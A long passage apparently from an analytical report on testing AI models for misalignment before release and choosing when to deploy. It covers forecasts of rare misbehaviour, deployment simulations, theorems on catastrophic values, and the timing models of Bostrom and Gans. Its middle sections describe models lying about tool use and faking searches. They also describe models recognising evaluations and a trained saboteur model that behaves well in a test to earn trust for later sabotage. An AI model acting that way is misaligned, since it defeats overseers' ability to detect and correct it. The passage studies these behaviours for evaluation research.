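They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. In a made-up example, the worst 1 in 100 prompts each have at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing the behavior, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 percent chance. Between those points −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. On the straight line it falls by another third each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 4.6 percent for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 12.9 percent for the worst in 100,000. A tester who had sent each of 1,000 such prompts once would very probably not have seen the behavior.

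Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Forecasts that are too low matter most here, because they let failing models through. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

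They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different system prompts. They forecast how often a system prompt would lead it to choose the misaligned answer, using only tests in which no prompt had done so. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, which is large but far smaller than the simpler method's typical error, a factor of more than 12,000.

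Such forecasts can raise a test's detection rate, because they let a developer flag a model that never misbehaved in the test. Forecasts that are too high will also cause some false alarms. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which stops being true when attackers adapt or users find new uses for the model. It also can't forecast a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

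Another approach is to generate realistic examples of a rare behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for doing this and finds that none of the earlier training methods beats a simple baseline. The baseline samples from the model until it has genuine examples of the behaviour, then trains a copy of the model to produce more. The baseline is therefore least useful for failures so rare that sampling until one turns up is impractical.

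### Predictions checked after release

A developer can also predict how often a model will misbehave and check the prediction after release. OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next response. AI graders counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these responses and, after the release, counted the same kinds in real ones.

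For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final predictions after the release but before looking at the results. Four of the twenty categories show how mixed the predictions were, with rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
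| Making up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The prediction was too low by a factor of 21. If OpenAI had held back any model with a predicted rate above 10 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed, although its real rate was more than three times that limit. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

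The simulation correctly predicted the direction of twelve of the thirteen large changes in the rate of disallowed content across three releases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts correctly predicted seven. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming no change. It did better than that assumption mainly when the rate had changed a lot, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

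The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They ran the search in hindsight and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. With about 700,000 responses, the search should find new failures that occur at least once in 35,000 responses. This is a weaker guarantee than 3/n would give, because the researchers assumed that a pattern would have to appear ten times to be detected and allowed for several new patterns at once. At ten million responses a day, a failure just below that limit would happen nearly 300 times a day.

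This work gives a developer a reasonable idea of how wrong its estimates of common, visible misbehaviour are. It is much less informative about a model that conceals its aims, because the graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception.

### When the model recognises the test

Williams and colleagues also measured how well GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. Separate copies of the model read finished conversations and classified each one. They correctly identified between 98.9 and 100 percent of conversations from each of six kinds of conventional test, and mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests. They recognised 99.99 percent of conversations from one of the six, a set of tests for scheming that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, introduced in September 2025.

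A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In 26.8 percent of cases in the scheming tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. It may have noticed more often without writing it down. Noticing a test also doesn't necessarily change what a model does, so none of these figures is the share of failing models that would pass because they recognised the test.

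One of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained shows how a misaligned model could pass an alignment test. In a test conversation, an employee without authority ordered it to release another model outside the company. The saboteur, whose goal was to harm Anthropic, reasoned that obeying would do so, but that if this was a test, refusing would earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It refused, as an aligned model should. The auditor could read its reasoning, but the refusal would have looked like evidence of alignment in a test that recorded only its actions.

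Suppose that half of the failing models that the example's test would have flagged recognise that they are being tested and behave well. The detection rate falls from 60 to 30 percent, and the test's value falls from 3.40 to 0.08 × 0.3 × 90 − 0.92 = 1.24. The value falls by more than half because the test catches half as many failing models but raises the same number of false alarms.

| Share of would-be flags that recognise the test and pass | Detection rate | Value of the test | Probability of failure after a pass |
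| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 3.40 | 3.7% |
| A quarter | 45% | 2.32 | 5.0% |
| Half | 30% | 1.24 | 6.3% |
| Three quarters | 15% | 0.16 | 7.6% |

Above about 79 percent, the test has no value. The only sign of this in the developer's results would be somewhat fewer flags. The developer would still believe that a model that passes has a 3.7 percent chance of failure, when the true chance was close to 8 percent.

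More realistic tests should help. The copies of GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1 percent of the simulated deployments as tests, about the same as for real conversations. Simulation is harder when a model works with files and online services, but Williams and colleagues made progress there too. They had a second model imitate the results of the first model's actions, then asked a judge which of two runs was real. At first, the judge picked the imitation 11.6 percent of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code and records of past results, the judge picked the imitation 49.5 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Anthropic has measured the realism of its coding audits in a similar way.

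Tests built from old conversations are realistic, but they give a model few chances to do something catastrophic. To see what a model does with such a chance, a developer usually has to invent one, and the model may then notice that the situation is artificial.

### Near-perfect agreement and catastrophic models

Even a test far stricter than any real one can pass a catastrophic model. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an idealised developer. A function f measures how much people value each possible state of the world, and a function g measures how much the model values it. The developer can't make g equal to f, but it can guarantee that g is close to f in some specified way, called a proxy condition. It deploys any model that meets this condition.

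The model then optimises the world for g. As its optimising power k grows without limit, all the probability moves to states that maximise g. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if this drives the expected value to people down to its minimum for any starting probabilities and any method of optimisation.

In their simplest version, there are N states with values between 0 and 1, and the proxy condition is that f and g differ on at most a share β of the states. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic g can meet the condition exactly when β is at least 1/N, which allows f and g to differ on one state. In the proof, g is the same as f except that the state people like least has the value 1.

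Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. A model could agree with people on the first three but value the crash at 1.0. If people consider some states perfect and distinguish at least three levels of value, the condition can be looser, because a catastrophic model then has to disagree with them about every perfect state as well as the worst one.

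Twenty switches have about a million possible states. Under the 3/n rule, showing by random checks that the model disagrees on less than one state in a million takes about three million checks without a disagreement, roughly three times as many as checking every state once.

The second version allows a continuous range of states, and people's values, f, and the model's values, g, both vary smoothly between 0 and 1. The condition is that the probability of f and g differing by more than a tolerance α is below β. For any α and β above zero, some catastrophic g meets this condition. Adding a spike to f at the worst state produces such a g if the spike is so thin that sampling almost never lands on it.

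In the third version, the model cares about everything that people care about but trades these things off differently. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The possible damage depends on the outcomes in which one thing can't be improved without giving up some of another. If people value one of these outcomes very little, some model could meet the condition and still steer the world there.

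These theorems show that catastrophic models can exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say this, and describe the thin spike as not particularly natural. Their result means that no test of this kind is guaranteed to catch every catastrophic model, but a developer can't use it to tell whether the detection rate is 10 percent or 99.9 percent.

The theorems also assume unlimited optimisation, and this assumption matters a lot. In one of the paper's examples, an optimiser gives each state a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(k × g), where g is the value the model assigns to the state and k is how strongly it optimises. Suppose there are a million equally likely states, and the model assigns a value of 1 to one disastrous state and 0.5 to all the others. The chance of ending up in the disastrous state is 0.015 percent with k = 10 and 99.8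 percent with k = 40. A flaw that almost never matters in a weak model could therefore determine most of what a strong one does, which is a reason not to assume that a detection rate measured on one applies to the other. Cross and colleagues see this as a reason to limit how strongly a system optimises instead of relying only on training before deployment.

### Putting a range on the rates

A developer estimating a test's detection and false-alarm rates should first specify the failure it is worried about and the conditions of the test. It can then estimate each rate from small counts as Williams and colleagues do, by adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of models. With this adjustment, Anthropic's audit has a detection rate of 87.5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16.7 percent, which would make it worth 4.77 in the example. The first phase of the sandbagging audit has a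 detection rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 87.5 percent, which would make it worth nothing. An average of the two audits' rates would describe neither a model that sabotages openly nor one that hides its abilities.

The detection rate should also give more weight to worse failures. Take the earlier case in which nine failures in ten cause a loss of 50 and the tenth causes a loss of 450. If the test catches 65 percent of the first group but only 15 percent of the second, it catches 60 percent of failing models. But it prevents only 40 percent of the expected loss, so its value is 1.96 instead of the 3.40 calculated from the 60 percent rate.

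A developer might estimate that tests detect hidden misalignment between 15 and 60 percent of the time. The upper end is about what the best tool achieved on planted behaviours. The lower end is the 22 percent from the hardest group, reduced on the assumption that a third of those models would recognise the test and pass. There is less evidence about false alarms, so a range of 5 to 30 percent would be largely a judgment.

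| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Value of the test | Probability of failure after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 5% | 3.86 | 3.5% |
| 60% | 30% | 1.56 | 4.7% |
| 15% | 5% | 0.62 | 7.2% |
| 15% | 30% | 0 | 9.6% |

In the bottom row, the test flags aligned models more often than misaligned ones, so a pass slightly lowers the probability that a model is aligned. A developer that reported only the middle of each range would hide that possibility.

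If the four rows are equally likely and the developer doesn't know which is right, it should act on the average rates, 37.5 and 17.5 percent. The test is then worth 1.09. If the developer could find out the true rates first, it would ignore the test in the bottom row, and the test would be worth 1.51 on average. Measuring the test's accuracy is therefore worth up to 0.42 for this release alone, and the developer can reuse the measurements for later releases as long as the test and the models remain similar.

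## Deciding whether to wait for better evidence

A developer can often get better evidence about a model's alignment by postponing its release. The delay lets researchers study the model for longer, build more accurate tests and learn from work on similar models. This is learning by waiting, in which evidence accumulates with time and research whether or not anyone uses the model. But people go without the model during the delay, and a successor may replace it soon after its release.

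### The option value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a planner deciding whether to develop a natural area. The planner doesn't yet know how much people will value the area in its natural state. It can develop the area later, but it can't restore the area once developed. Leaving the area alone therefore has the extra benefit of letting the planner choose again when it knows more. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner with no aversion to risk should count this benefit. They called it quasi-option value, and many economists now speak of the option value of waiting.

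In the same year, the French economist Claude Henry showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average, and then compares the options as if the averages were certain, will choose the irreversible option too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their simplest example, a company can build a factory for $1,600 that makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. Widgets sell for $200 this year, and from next year they will sell permanently for either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has an expected value of $600, so by the usual calculation the company should build. But if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected value is $773. By waiting, the company gives up a year of sales but avoids building a factory that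 would be worth less than it cost if the price fell.

An AI developer can make the same mistake by comparing deployment now, worth 2.0 in the main example, with holding the model back forever, worth 0. A third possibility is to hold the model back until the evidence improves. Suppose that waiting brings perfect evidence and preserves a share b of the gain. The developer then releases the model only if alignment works:

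value of waiting = 0.92 × 10 × b = 9.2b

Whether this is enough depends on what the developer could do instead. To convert b into a length of time, suppose the model would produce its gain evenly over twelve months, and a successor would replace it at the end of that period even if deployment were delayed. The developer then loses a twelfth of the gain for each month it waits.

| Alternative to waiting | Value of the alternative | Waiting is better if b exceeds | Longest wait worth accepting |
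| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now | 2.00 | 22% | 9.4 months |
| Deploy if the model passes the weak test | 5.40 | 59% | 5.0 months |
| Deploy now, with perfect late evidence and half the loss recoverable | 5.60 | 61% | 4.7 months |
| Test first, then deploy with the same late evidence | 6.84 | 74% | 3.1 months |

Good early evidence weakens the case for waiting, because the developer has less left to learn. A reliable way to withdraw the model also weakens it. A developer with neither should be willing to wait up to nine months to find out whether the model is aligned, while one with both should be willing to wait about three.

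The developer can also run the test first and wait only if it flags the model. That adds 0.92b to the value of testing, since the 9.2 percent of models that are sound but flagged can now be released late instead of never. Holding back every model, including those that pass, is then worthwhile only if b is above 65 percent, or above 83 percent if half the loss is recoverable.

### How long to wait when evidence comes gradually

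Waiting rarely brings perfect evidence on a date known in advance. Suppose instead that researchers study the undeployed model and have some chance each month of finding the fault in a failing one. They never accuse a sound model. A late release still risks the whole loss of 90, because the harm could happen quickly. If researchers find a fault at rate λ a month, a developer that waits w months and then deploys unless they have found one can expect:

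value = 9.2 × (1 − w / 12) − 7.2 × e^(−λw)

Each month of waiting loses 9.2 / 12, or about 0.77, in value. The developer should keep waiting as long as the expected benefit of finding a fault in the next month is greater than that loss.

| Average time to find a fault (1/λ) | Best wait | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 months | none | 2.00 |
| 5 months | 3.2 months | 2.95 |
| 3.5 months | 3.5 months | 3.87 |
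| 2 months | 3.1 months | 5.30 |
| 1 month | 2.2 months | 6.72 |
| Half a month | 1.5 months | 7.69 |

When research is slow, the first month of waiting saves only 0.72, so the developer should release the model at once. A short wait finds most faults if research is fast. The developer should wait longest when research speed is intermediate, so it can't infer from slow progress alone that it should wait longer.

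The calculation assumes that the developer knows how fast its researchers find faults. If they have found nothing after three months, the model may be sound or the research may be worse than the developer thought. In the worst case, the researchers can't find the fault at all, and the developer gives up a quarter of the gain without learning anything.

### Why the prospect of learning doesn't always favour caution

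Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better evidence can make the best commitment today either smaller or larger. He compared decision-makers who expect more or less informative evidence, in Blackwell's sense, and found that the direction depends on how today's commitment changes what the decision-maker can gain from later choices. So there is no general rule that people should avoid irreversible steps whenever they expect to learn more, although the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry can seem to imply one.

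The earlier example with a 15 percent prior shows how the prospect of learning can make a developer less cautious. With half the loss recoverable, the prospect of perfect late evidence raised the value of deploying from −5 to 1.75. If the same evidence would arrive even without deployment, waiting for it is worth 0.85 × 10 × b, or 8.5b, where b is the share of the gain that waiting preserves. The developer should therefore deploy now if waiting would preserve less than about 21 percent of the gain.

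In this case, a developer can partly reverse a deployment but cannot recover the time lost by waiting. Arrow and Fisher's planner faced no irreversible loss from waiting, because the planner could leave the natural area alone for a while and still develop it later. A developer needs to consider what each choice, including waiting, would make irreversible.

### Spreading a new technology through an economy

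*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies the option value of waiting to a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a faster-improving one, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. A planner who cares about everyone's output and damages decides which sectors should switch and when.

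Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random time, at an average rate λ per year. The longer it fails to arrive, the less likely it is to be coming at all. Let μ be the probability that it is. In each year without a disaster, μ changes at the rate:

−λ × μ × (1 − μ)

This is learning by waiting, because the rate of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity. They also think it is reasonable, because people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. The economist Joshua Gans has replied that learning may depend on use.

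If a disaster strikes, a sector that uses the new technology may be unable to switch back. Let η be the probability of this. The authors give the example of schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after finding that they harm learning. The planner should let a sector adopt the new technology when:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is trapped

The loss is the old technology's output, which the sector can no longer produce, plus the new technology's damages net of its output, both discounted over all future years. Sectors differ in how much damage the new technology could do. At any moment, sectors with potential damages below a threshold should adopt the technology and the others should wait. The threshold rises as μ falls and as the technology improves, so the sectors where it could do the least damage adopt first.

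In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be trapped, with damages between one and five times their output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4 percent. The formula for the threshold gives these rates of adoption for two growth rates of the new technology:

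| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using the technology, 3.8% growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, even though the probability of a disaster falls by less each decade. The planner balances expected damages against output, so adoption depends on the proportional fall in that probability. When it drops from 4 to 2 percent, the planner can tolerate roughly twice the damages.

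The more productive technology should spread more slowly, taking nearly 60 years instead of about 40. It starts spreading slightly sooner because it overtakes the old technology sooner. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the damages in a trapped sector grow at the technology's own rate. With a discount rate of 4 percent, damages growing by 2.6 percent a year are worth about 71 times the first year's damages, and damages growing by 3.8 percent are worth 500 times the first year's. Faster growth also means that delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit, since most of the benefit lies far in the future.

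The result depends on damages continuing forever and growing almost as fast as the planner discounts them. If people eventually found a way out of the trapped sectors, the factor of 500 would shrink greatly. The result also assumes that damages exceed benefits after a disaster. In sectors where they don't, faster growth can speed up adoption instead.

The early delay has a simpler cause. The new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so adopting it immediately gains nothing. If it were more than 25 percent more productive at the start, the planner would let the safest sectors adopt it at once, even with a 20 percent chance of disaster. Many present AI systems are already useful, so we can infer little about them from the exact numbers of years. The order of adoption is a more useful guide. An AI developer could follow it by allowing a new model to summarise documents,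 for example, while waiting for better evidence before letting it manage a power grid.

### Learning whether a model is safe and making it safer

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology becomes more productive over time but no safer. A disaster in year 40 would do more damage than one in year 1, because the technology would be more capable by then. The only safety benefit the planner gets from waiting is information. A developer that delays a release usually also hopes to find and repair faults.

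Learning and repair are easy to confuse because a developer may describe both as reducing the risk. Repair lowers the average probability of failure, but learning can't be expected to change it. In the main example, the weak test lowers the probability from 8 to 3.7 percent for models that pass and raises it to 34.3 percent for models that fail, and the weighted average is still 8 percent.

How much the difference matters depends on the prior. Suppose that a delay either reveals for certain whether alignment works or makes every failing model sound:

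| Prior probability of failure | Value if the delay reveals the truth | Value if the delay repairs every fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 9.2b | 10b |
| 50% | 5b | 10b |
| 95% | 0.5b | 10b |

At an 8 percent prior probability of misalignment, learning whether the model is aligned is nearly as good as a complete repair, because most models are sound. At 95 percent, it mainly confirms that the developer shouldn't deploy. A developer that expects misalignment should therefore put most of its effort into repairing the model or gathering evidence that shows how to repair it. Such evidence can be valuable even if it never changes an immediate release decision.

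A repair also needs checking. If developers train a model until it passes a test, they may have removed the fault, or they may have just taught the model to pass. In the second case, the risk appears to fall only because the test now detects the fault less often than the developers assume.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom mainly studies delay as a way to make AI safer. He asks when to launch superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The patient can wait for a safer operation but may die first.

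In his basic model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine cuts everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Success therefore adds 1,360 years per person and failure takes away 40, so the break-even probability of failure for an immediate launch is 1,360 / 1,400, or 97 percent.

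The same formula gave 10 percent for the AI developer, whose loss was nine times its gain. Here the gain is 34 times the loss. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even probability would fall to 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people postpone the launch. Safety work reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people continue to die of ordinary causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Let r be the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula for the best date shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to:

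(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk reaches 18.6 percent. At that point, another year of safety work would prevent about as much expected loss of life as would result from ordinary deaths during that year. The initial risk affects only the length of the wait, which is 9.4 years from 50 percent and about eight months from 20 percent.

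The delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a range of assumptions are:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
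| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch, as in the example of researchers looking for a fault. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small. If the risk instead starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, a year's delay would remove half a percentage point of risk, while 2.5 percent of people would die during it. Even if half of them would have died in a failed launch, the delay would lose more lives than it saved. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8 percent a year.

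People who recalculated each year would get a wait one year shorter each time, because the risk at which they should launch stays the same while the actual risk falls. Recalculating would therefore not produce endless delays, as one commenter worried it would. People might still procrastinate for other reasons. Bostrom mentions the tendency to give far too much weight to the immediate future, which could lead people to postpone the launch whenever the date arrived.

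In this version of the model, everyone knows from the beginning how the risk will fall, so nobody learns anything by waiting. People could choose the launch date on the first day and keep to it whatever happened. The delay therefore has no option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense, and its benefit is that it gives time for repair.

The recommended delays are sensitive to how people value the future. With an initial risk of 50 percent and 1 percent progress, discounting future years by 3 percent changes the advice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the advice changes back to launching now. Bostrom presents the general pattern as robust, and the effects of fast and slow progress hold in many of his variations, but the particular dates often change.

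### Pausing between capability and deployment

Bostrom also considers what happens if safety work progresses faster once the system exists. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Afterward they can examine the real system, and may use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects the easiest problems to be solved first, so progress is very fast at first and then slows down.

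In one scenario, the system is available now and safety work reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years and 2 percent after that. If the initial risk is 5 percent, the best pause is 0.3 years (3.6 months). If it is 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years.

These dates are exactly when the assumed rates drop, 0.3 and 1.3 years after the start. They usefully illustrate ending a pause when safety work slows, but they aren't independent evidence that a pause of about a year is best. If the initial risk is 50 percent, a 1.3-year pause still leaves a 26 percent chance that the AI kills everyone.

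If people can also choose how fast to develop the system, Bostrom often finds it best to develop it quickly, then pause before launching it. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take five years to develop, with the risk starting at 50 percent and falling by 5 percent a year during that time. The best choice in his model is to skip those five years, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed.

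That advice holds only if the burst of safety progress is just as fast for researchers who have skipped the preparation. It might be slower, because researchers who arrive five years early will have fewer methods to try on the real system. If they would have used those years to build good tests, hurrying would make the pause less valuable. The model can't show whether the burst would be slower, because it fixes the size of the burst in advance.

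It also treats the pause as safe apart from ordinary dangers, although an undeployed model can still cause harm, as happened in the incidents at OpenAI. The pause is more valuable when the people studying the model can contain it.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a real pause could go wrong. People might pause too early and then be unwilling to pause again when it mattered more. Development might move to less careful companies or to the military. If computing hardware and algorithms improved during the pause, progress might be dangerously sudden afterward. A temporary pause might also become permanent. He considers a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when competitors catch up, although the harm from losing the lead must then be considered too. For these reasons, he says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

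### Letting the date depend on tests

In a separate version, Bostrom lets people learn about the risk while safety work reduces it as before. They don't know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Each time the risk falls by 20 percent, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe therefore passes 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time. A single pass hardly distinguishes them, but repeated failures soon reveal a system with an 80 percent risk.

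People can now choose a policy instead of a date. They launch early if the system keeps passing, and continue working on it if it keeps failing. He compares this with the best fixed delay in each of eight scenarios, two of which start with the system already available:

| Safety progress from 1.3 to 6.3 years | Average launch without tests | Average launch with tests | Risk without tests | Risk with tests | Gain from testing |
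| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% a year | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| 10% a year | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |

With 10 percent progress, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and slightly raises the average risk. People are still better off because they no longer hold back every system for 6.3 years just because some are dangerous. As Epstein's work would suggest, the prospect of learning can reduce delay and even increase risk.

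The gains in the eight scenarios range from 0.06 to 3.58 percent. Bostrom attributes their small size partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that real tests may also improve the direction of safety work, a benefit the model leaves out. He warns that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to change the launch date in response to the results.

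### Objections to counting only people alive today

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of existing people and gives no independent weight to people who might be born later. On this view, human extinction is bad because it kills everyone now living, and the loss of all future generations does not make it worse. He leaves to later work the question of when to launch if future people also count.

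Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The online discussion of the paper contains more detailed objections. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, pointed out that existing people want many things besides long and pleasant lives, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Some also want to live in a world they can understand.

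Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can make progress by working out what each part implies. He agreed that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but said that concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the separate analysis he had set aside. This is a fair defence of studying the view, but it implies that the launch dates leave out something many living people care about.

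Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected more strongly. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. He also complained that the paper often omits its qualifications, as in its unconditional claim that surgery is the right analogy.

Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and that their behaviour is closer to the person-affecting view than to one that counts all possible people equally. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He said almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily.

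Another commenter defended Bostrom by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. The commenter also argued that low birth rates and slow action on climate change suggest weak concern for the distant future. This is evidence against giving future people equal weight, but the model's dates follow only if future people are given no weight at all.

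Another objection is that the model only adds up expected years of life, so a 97 percent chance of killing everyone scores the same as certainly killing 97 percent of people to give the others 1,400 years each. The commenter who raised this thought most people would reject the second deal. They should like the first even less if they care at all about the future, since nobody would survive to rebuild. Bostrom replied that 97 percent is only the point at which life expectancy starts to fall, and that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He also said that some people care about how unequal the outcomes are, and that deliberately killing a random group may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress isn't.

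Giving future generations some weight can change the answer a great deal. Suppose their existence is worth V years of life for each person alive today, with or without superintelligence, and only a failed launch would prevent it. The break-even probability for an immediate launch becomes 1,360 / (1,400 + V). It falls to 10 percent if V is 12,200 years, or about 160 lifetimes of 75 years. Someone who expects humanity to last for many thousands of generations could easily put V higher than that, even after heavily discounting the interests of people not yet born.

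Much less concern for future generations is enough to change the best date. One commenter calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from about 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk at launch falls from 18.6 to 6.3 percent. Near the best date for people alive today, a long delay reduces their life expectancy relatively little because the lower chance of losing everyone partly offsets the extra deaths from waiting.

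## Deploying in stages when only use brings evidence

The case for waiting depends on researchers being able to find or remove faults in a model nobody is using. Some faults may depend on what users ask for and what they do with the answers, and researchers may also run out of useful tests. If so, the developer can learn more only by deploying the model, not by postponing its release, and has to decide how widely to deploy it at first.

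### Gans's two-period model

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024), the planner learns only from use, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns as time passes. In the first of two periods, Gans's planner chooses a scale of use x, from 0 (no use) to 1 (full scale). If the technology is harmful, the probability that the harm comes to light by the end of the period is also x, so use at a tenth of full scale has a 10 percent chance of revealing it. If the technology is harmless, there are no false alarms. The planner then chooses the scale for the second period.

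Each unit of use brings a benefit b, and also a damage d if the technology is harmful. Setting b = 10 and d = 100 reproduces the main example, because full-scale use then gains 10 with a sound model and loses 90 with a failing one. The gain or loss now occurs once in each period, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible, so the developer can withdraw a model that proves harmful and avoid the second period's loss. The first period's loss still stands. If p is the probability of failure, deploying at full scale is worth:

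b − p × d + 0.9 × (1 − p) × b

Deploying has positive expected value if p is below (1 + 0.9) × b / (d + 0.9 × b) = 19 / 109, or 17.4 percent. Without learning, the limit would be the usual 10 percent. At a prior of 15 percent, the developer expects to lose 5 in the first period and gain 7.65 in the second, so deploying is worth 2.65. The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to 20.9 percent, but the algebra in its proof gives a plus sign.

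A failing model left in use would lose 90 in the first period and, after discounting, 81 in the second. Withdrawal averts the loss of 81, so the recoverable share is 47 percent of the total. With that share, the earlier break-even formula again gives 17.4 percent.

If adoption is irreversible, whatever share the developer deploys in the first period stays in use in the second, even if it turns out to be harmful. The developer can only refrain from expanding. At a prior of 8 percent, a first stage of size x is worth:

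2.0 × x + 0.9 × [2.0 + 7.2 × x × (1 − x)]

Deploying at full scale for one period without evidence is worth 2.0, and perfect information is worth 7.2. Evidence from the first stage is worth only part of that 7.2, because the stage has to be large enough to reveal the failure (x) and small enough to leave something to protect (1 − x).

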